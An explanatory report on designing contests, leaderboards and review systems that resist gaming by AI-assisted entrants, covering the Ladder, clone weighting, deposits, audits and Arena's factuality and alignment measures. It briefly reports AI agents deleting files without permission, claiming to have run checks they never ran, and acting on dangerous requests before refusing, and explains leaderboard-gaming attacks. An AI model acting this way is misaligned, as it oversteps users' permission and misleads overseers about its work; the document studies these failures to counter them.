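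### Code from strangers

Reviewing a code change can take longer than writing it, particularly if an agent wrote it in minutes. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan (2025) collected more than 456,000 changes proposed by five coding agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Agents worked faster than people, but projects accepted their changes less often. One developer using an agent submitted as many changes in three days as in the previous three years.

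Acceptance rates can still be high. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code and found that projects had accepted 83.8% of them. Just over half of the accepted changes needed no revision. However, a project's own developers also use these agents, and they know what the project needs and can often get a colleague to review their work. The acceptance rate for changes from strangers' agents may be much lower.

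Projects have begun to restrict submissions from strangers. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off proposed changes entirely or accept them only from existing collaborators. Other projects, like matplotlib, still accept changes from outsiders but require a person who understands the code to take part. Shutting out strangers spares reviewers their submissions but also keeps out newcomers with good work. Matplotlib's approach keeps the project open, but a reviewer has to work out whether the person really understands the change.

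### Science conferences

Theoretical computer scientists face the same difficulty with research papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules for 2027 allow each author at most five papers, which must be submitted publicly and under the authors' own names. Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

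The limit of five papers per author did not keep the total down. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier editions. The total might have been higher without the rules, but the limit can't do much to contain it, since 333 people working alone could submit that many.

The video and the public list work differently, by changing the consequences for an author who submits a weak paper. Explaining a proof is easy for someone who understands it and awkward for someone who doesn't, so the video requirement deters careless authors more than careful ones, which a uniform entry fee or deposit would not do. The videos also give reviewers more to watch. If each lasted ten minutes, watching them all once would take 278 hours.

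ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but only one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. The lower limit for newcomers should stop people from flooding the conference under new names more effectively than a single limit for everyone. But a newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back, while an established author can submit 20 of any quality.

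## Which rules make an arena harder to game?

Limits on submissions save the judges' time, but an entrant can still game the entries it is allowed. Bridging and results-based quotas on Community Notes, and Arena's correction for style, make some kinds of gaming less rewarding. None of them reliably catches a well-written error that appeals to judges on all sides. Nearly all of the other options open to operators burden honest entrants in some way.

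### Showing entrants less

An entrant that can test often enough will eventually get a lucky score. This is a familiar problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and the organiser scores them against hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose that the organiser show a new score only if it beats the last one shown by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. The organiser also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin.

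With a margin of 1 point, five submissions might go like this:

| Score on the hidden answers | Score the team sees |
|---|---|
| 70.2 | 70 |
| 70.9 | 70 |
| 69.8 | 70 |
| 71.6 | 72 |
| 72.3 | 72 |

The team can't tell that its second submission did slightly better than its first, so it can't build on a difference that may be luck.

Blum and Hardt measure the error as the gap between the score shown and the true performance of the team's best submission so far. With n hidden answers and k submissions, the Ladder keeps it, with high probability, to at most:

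constant × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under ordinary scoring, a determined team can push the error up in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit on error by only about 13%.

A team can attack ordinary scoring by submitting sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeping the sets that score above half, and combining them by majority vote. The combination does well on the answers used for the public ranking but no better than chance on any others. In simulations, this attack made ordinary scores badly misleading but barely affected the Ladder's. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, so honest teams would have lost little.

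The simplest version assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with 27 accounts requires about 27 times as many. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that avoids this assumption by comparing each submission with the current holder of each rank.

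Arena could use a similar rule for private variants, but the rule would also hide real progress. Suppose each variant's score has a typical error of 10 points. With a margin of 28 points, a variant no better than the last would pass by luck about 2% of the time. A variant that was truly 20 points better would pass only 29% of the time. With four times as many votes, Arena could halve the margin, and the better variant would pass 80% of the time.

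Requiring a minimum margin filters out luck but not voters' biases. A trick that exploits those biases to gain 40 points passes as easily as a real improvement worth 40. Secrecy also makes a ranking harder for outsiders to check.

### Copies of the same entry

A developer may also try to change the ranking by entering near-copies of a model. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B and 50 of 100 against model C, while B wins 65 of 100 against C. The table shows each model's average win rate before and after someone enters a copy of C.

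| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 55.0% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| With a copy of C | 53.3% | 56.7% | 45.0% |

Adding a copy of model C puts model B in first place by average win rate, although model A still beats B head to head. The copy helps B because B is unusually good against C, an advantage that a single score per model can't express. If one company owns both B and C, it has a reason to enter the copy. Bradley–Terry scores would give the same order as the average win rates if every pair received the same number of votes.

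In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia and colleagues study this problem in training models on human comparisons. Exact copies are easy to handle because a developer can pool their data beforehand, but pooling doesn't help with near-copies, such as an answer with one adjective swapped for a synonym. They therefore give an answer less weight the more it resembles others, so adding a near-copy hardly changes the result. In the example, counting C and its copy at half weight each would put A back in front, 55.0% to 52.5%.

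An arena would need its own measure of how similar two models are. Models from independent developers who built on the same open model might be given less weight unfairly, and a developer who entered copies on purpose could vary the copies' tone until they no longer scored as similar.

Weighting copies does not stop a developer from testing many variants and releasing the one that scored highest by luck. Publishing every variant's score, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended, would help, but developers have a fair reason to keep unreleased models from rivals. The operator could instead publish how many variants each developer tested and the spread of their scores, without naming the variants.

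Arena promises only that 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model being tested privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause the test and always publishes the score, so a developer cannot stop while its model is ahead. Developers can still withdraw a private variant at any point.

Arena could avoid most of the dispute by ranking a released model only on votes cast after its release. Lucky votes from private testing would then not affect the score, though the score would take longer to produce. A developer could still use its own panel of voters to pick a variant. If that variant won because it was better at pleasing voters, it would keep that advantage on Arena, but any luck it had with the panel would not carry over.

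### Charging for entry

Deposits address flooding. In the earlier bug bounty example, a $1 report that could win $500 was worth submitting at any chance above 0.2%, but worth everybody's trouble only above 2.6%. If the company takes a deposit D and returns it only for valid reports, a researcher gains by submitting when:

chance of success > (1 + D) / (500 + D)

A deposit of $12 raises the threshold to 2.5%, almost exactly the right level. Among reports barely worth submitting, staff would then review about 39 for each real flaw, down from 500. A deposit of $100 would raise the threshold to 17% and discourage many reports that deserve a review.

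A non-refundable fee of $12 has nearly the same effect on the weakest reports but costs good researchers more. Someone whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of $6 per report with the deposit and $12 with the fee.

Even a refundable deposit favours people with money. A student with 100 reports awaiting a decision would have $1,200 tied up, which a large company or a well-funded propagandist would hardly notice.

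A deposit would be hard to design for Community Notes, because about four in five AI notes in the R Street Institute's data never got a verdict. If X kept the deposits on those notes, writers would lose them only because raters lacked time. If X returned them, a writer could flood the programme with notes that nobody rates and lose nothing. A deposit would also give writers another reason to avoid contested subjects.

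### Random audits

An audit can catch errors that ordinary judges miss. Suppose a gamed entry earns the entrant g. Experts check a random share a of all entries against the truth. If they find gaming, the operator cancels the gain and imposes a penalty F. On average, gaming then earns (1 − a) × g − a × F, so it doesn't pay if:

a × (F + g) > g

With a gain of 100 and an audit rate of 5%, the penalty must exceed 1,900.

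Few operators can collect a penalty that large, because they can usually only expel the entrant. An expelled entrant may come back under a new name, so the penalty can't exceed the cost of returning. The table shows how often the operator would have to audit to deter a gain of 100.

| Cost of returning under a new name | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1,900 | 5% |
| 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |

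An established AI writer on Community Notes would lose its quota and its early access to posts if X expelled it, so occasional audits might be enough. A newcomer has little to lose beyond a phone number and 50 trial notes, so the operator should check its work more often. A hostile entrant with one large aim may accept any penalty, so an audit helps only if it comes before the entry appears. Community Notes has a delay before approved notes appear, and checkers could use that time to examine the notes likely to reach the most people.

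One person working full time could probably do this checking. Raters approved roughly 6,900 notes in June 2026, and checking 5% of them at half an hour each would take about 175 hours.

The larger drawback is that audits can penalise honest entrants by mistake. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested automated judges of whether an agent had exceeded its authority, and a human reviewer agreed with 97% of their decisions. In the disputed case it describes, the judge and the human disagreed about how far the agent's permission extended. If audits wrongly condemned 3% of the honest entries they checked, a writer with 1,000 honest notes and a 5% audit rate would expect one or two wrongful penalties of 1,900 each. Auditing more often with smaller penalties, and allowing appeals, is therefore safer.

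Arena's factuality ranking is the closest thing to a random audit in either of the two main arenas. Since July 2026, Arena has sampled battles at random, extracted the checkable claims from both answers, and had AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The model with the higher average wins that battle on factuality. By the launch, Arena had labelled more than two million claims, and 87% of those in its main text arena were true.

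Across models, factuality correlated positively but only weakly with voters' preferences. When Arena gave factuality more weight, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. If the search agents are reliable, this is good evidence that votes alone miss much of what an audit can find.

The rules sensibly don't penalise an answer for having no checkable claims, and an answer with a false claim loses even to one with none. But because the score uses an average, an entrant can raise its score by adding obvious truths. If one of five claims is false, 80% are true, and adding five obvious truths raises that to 90%. Counting false claims instead would prevent this, though it would penalise long answers that are mostly right.

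Factuality affects a model's position only if the visitor switches it on, and its default weight is then 25%. Most visitors may never see this measure, so developers have less reason to improve their models' scores on it.

### Measuring what agents do

Voters judge an agent mostly by what it tells them, so an operator should also measure what the agent did. Arena's Alignment Index covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims of completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions for the index and reported that newer generations did better. Even leading models had deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

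Arena can compare agents fairly using real sessions because it assigns a model to each session at random, so no model gets systematically easier users or tasks. It then compares the outcomes of each model's sessions with a common baseline. Some of these outcomes are users' reactions, such as praise or complaints. Others come from the computer, such as how many commands the agent needs to recover from an error or whether it calls a tool that doesn't exist, and an agent can't improve these by charming the user.

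That published account covers the performance rankings but does not explain how Arena measures alignment failures. The panel of AI models that now flags those failures comes from several labs, which matters because Arena has found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

An agent's final answer can be a poor guide to its actions. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports on a separate Arena safety test, published on 3 December, of 15 models that anyone can download. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each to every model five times, on computers cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs, but complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action, so a judge who read only the refusal would have approved.

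Automated measures need checking as well. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public rankings using only their published records. A general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialised one by 13 points on some customer-service tasks, but the grading program had scored only about half of the general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the remaining conversations closed the gap. Operators should therefore publish the share of sessions they graded and enough records for outsiders to repeat the grading.

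Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines task completion, praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with commands, but Arena ranks alignment separately. A model could therefore lead the index while often acting without permission. Combining the two rankings would give developers a stronger reason to fix such failures, but also to train their models to appear aligned to the panel.

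### Operators with a stake in the result

X competes in its own arena, and so does Arena. Arena entered Max, a system that passes each task to a suitable model, in its agent rankings. In October 2026 it also described training image models on five million of its votes. The training lifted one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in Arena's live ranking. It also rewarded explicit criteria, so some of the improvement may be real. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, and outside developers may not be able to train on as many votes.

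An operator that competes should label its own entries from the first day. If X had published its list of accounts earlier, Indicator would not have been wrong about who ran the leading AI writers. Limits should apply to each owner, not each account. Outsiders should get whatever data the operator's entry trains on. If privacy makes that impossible, the operator can show its entry's score but leave the entry out of the ranking.

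Rule changes need similar care. Before adopting a new quota formula, for example, X could apply it to past notes and publish which writers would gain. Readers could then see how much the treatment of deleted notes helps the Community Writer.

If entrants pay the operator, it should disclose which ones pay and how many private tests each has run. It should also set rules in advance for retiring models and excluding voters. If it can't publish every vote, it could let an outside auditor recompute the ranking from the full set under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should choose which decisions to examine, and no entrant should pay the auditor's fee.
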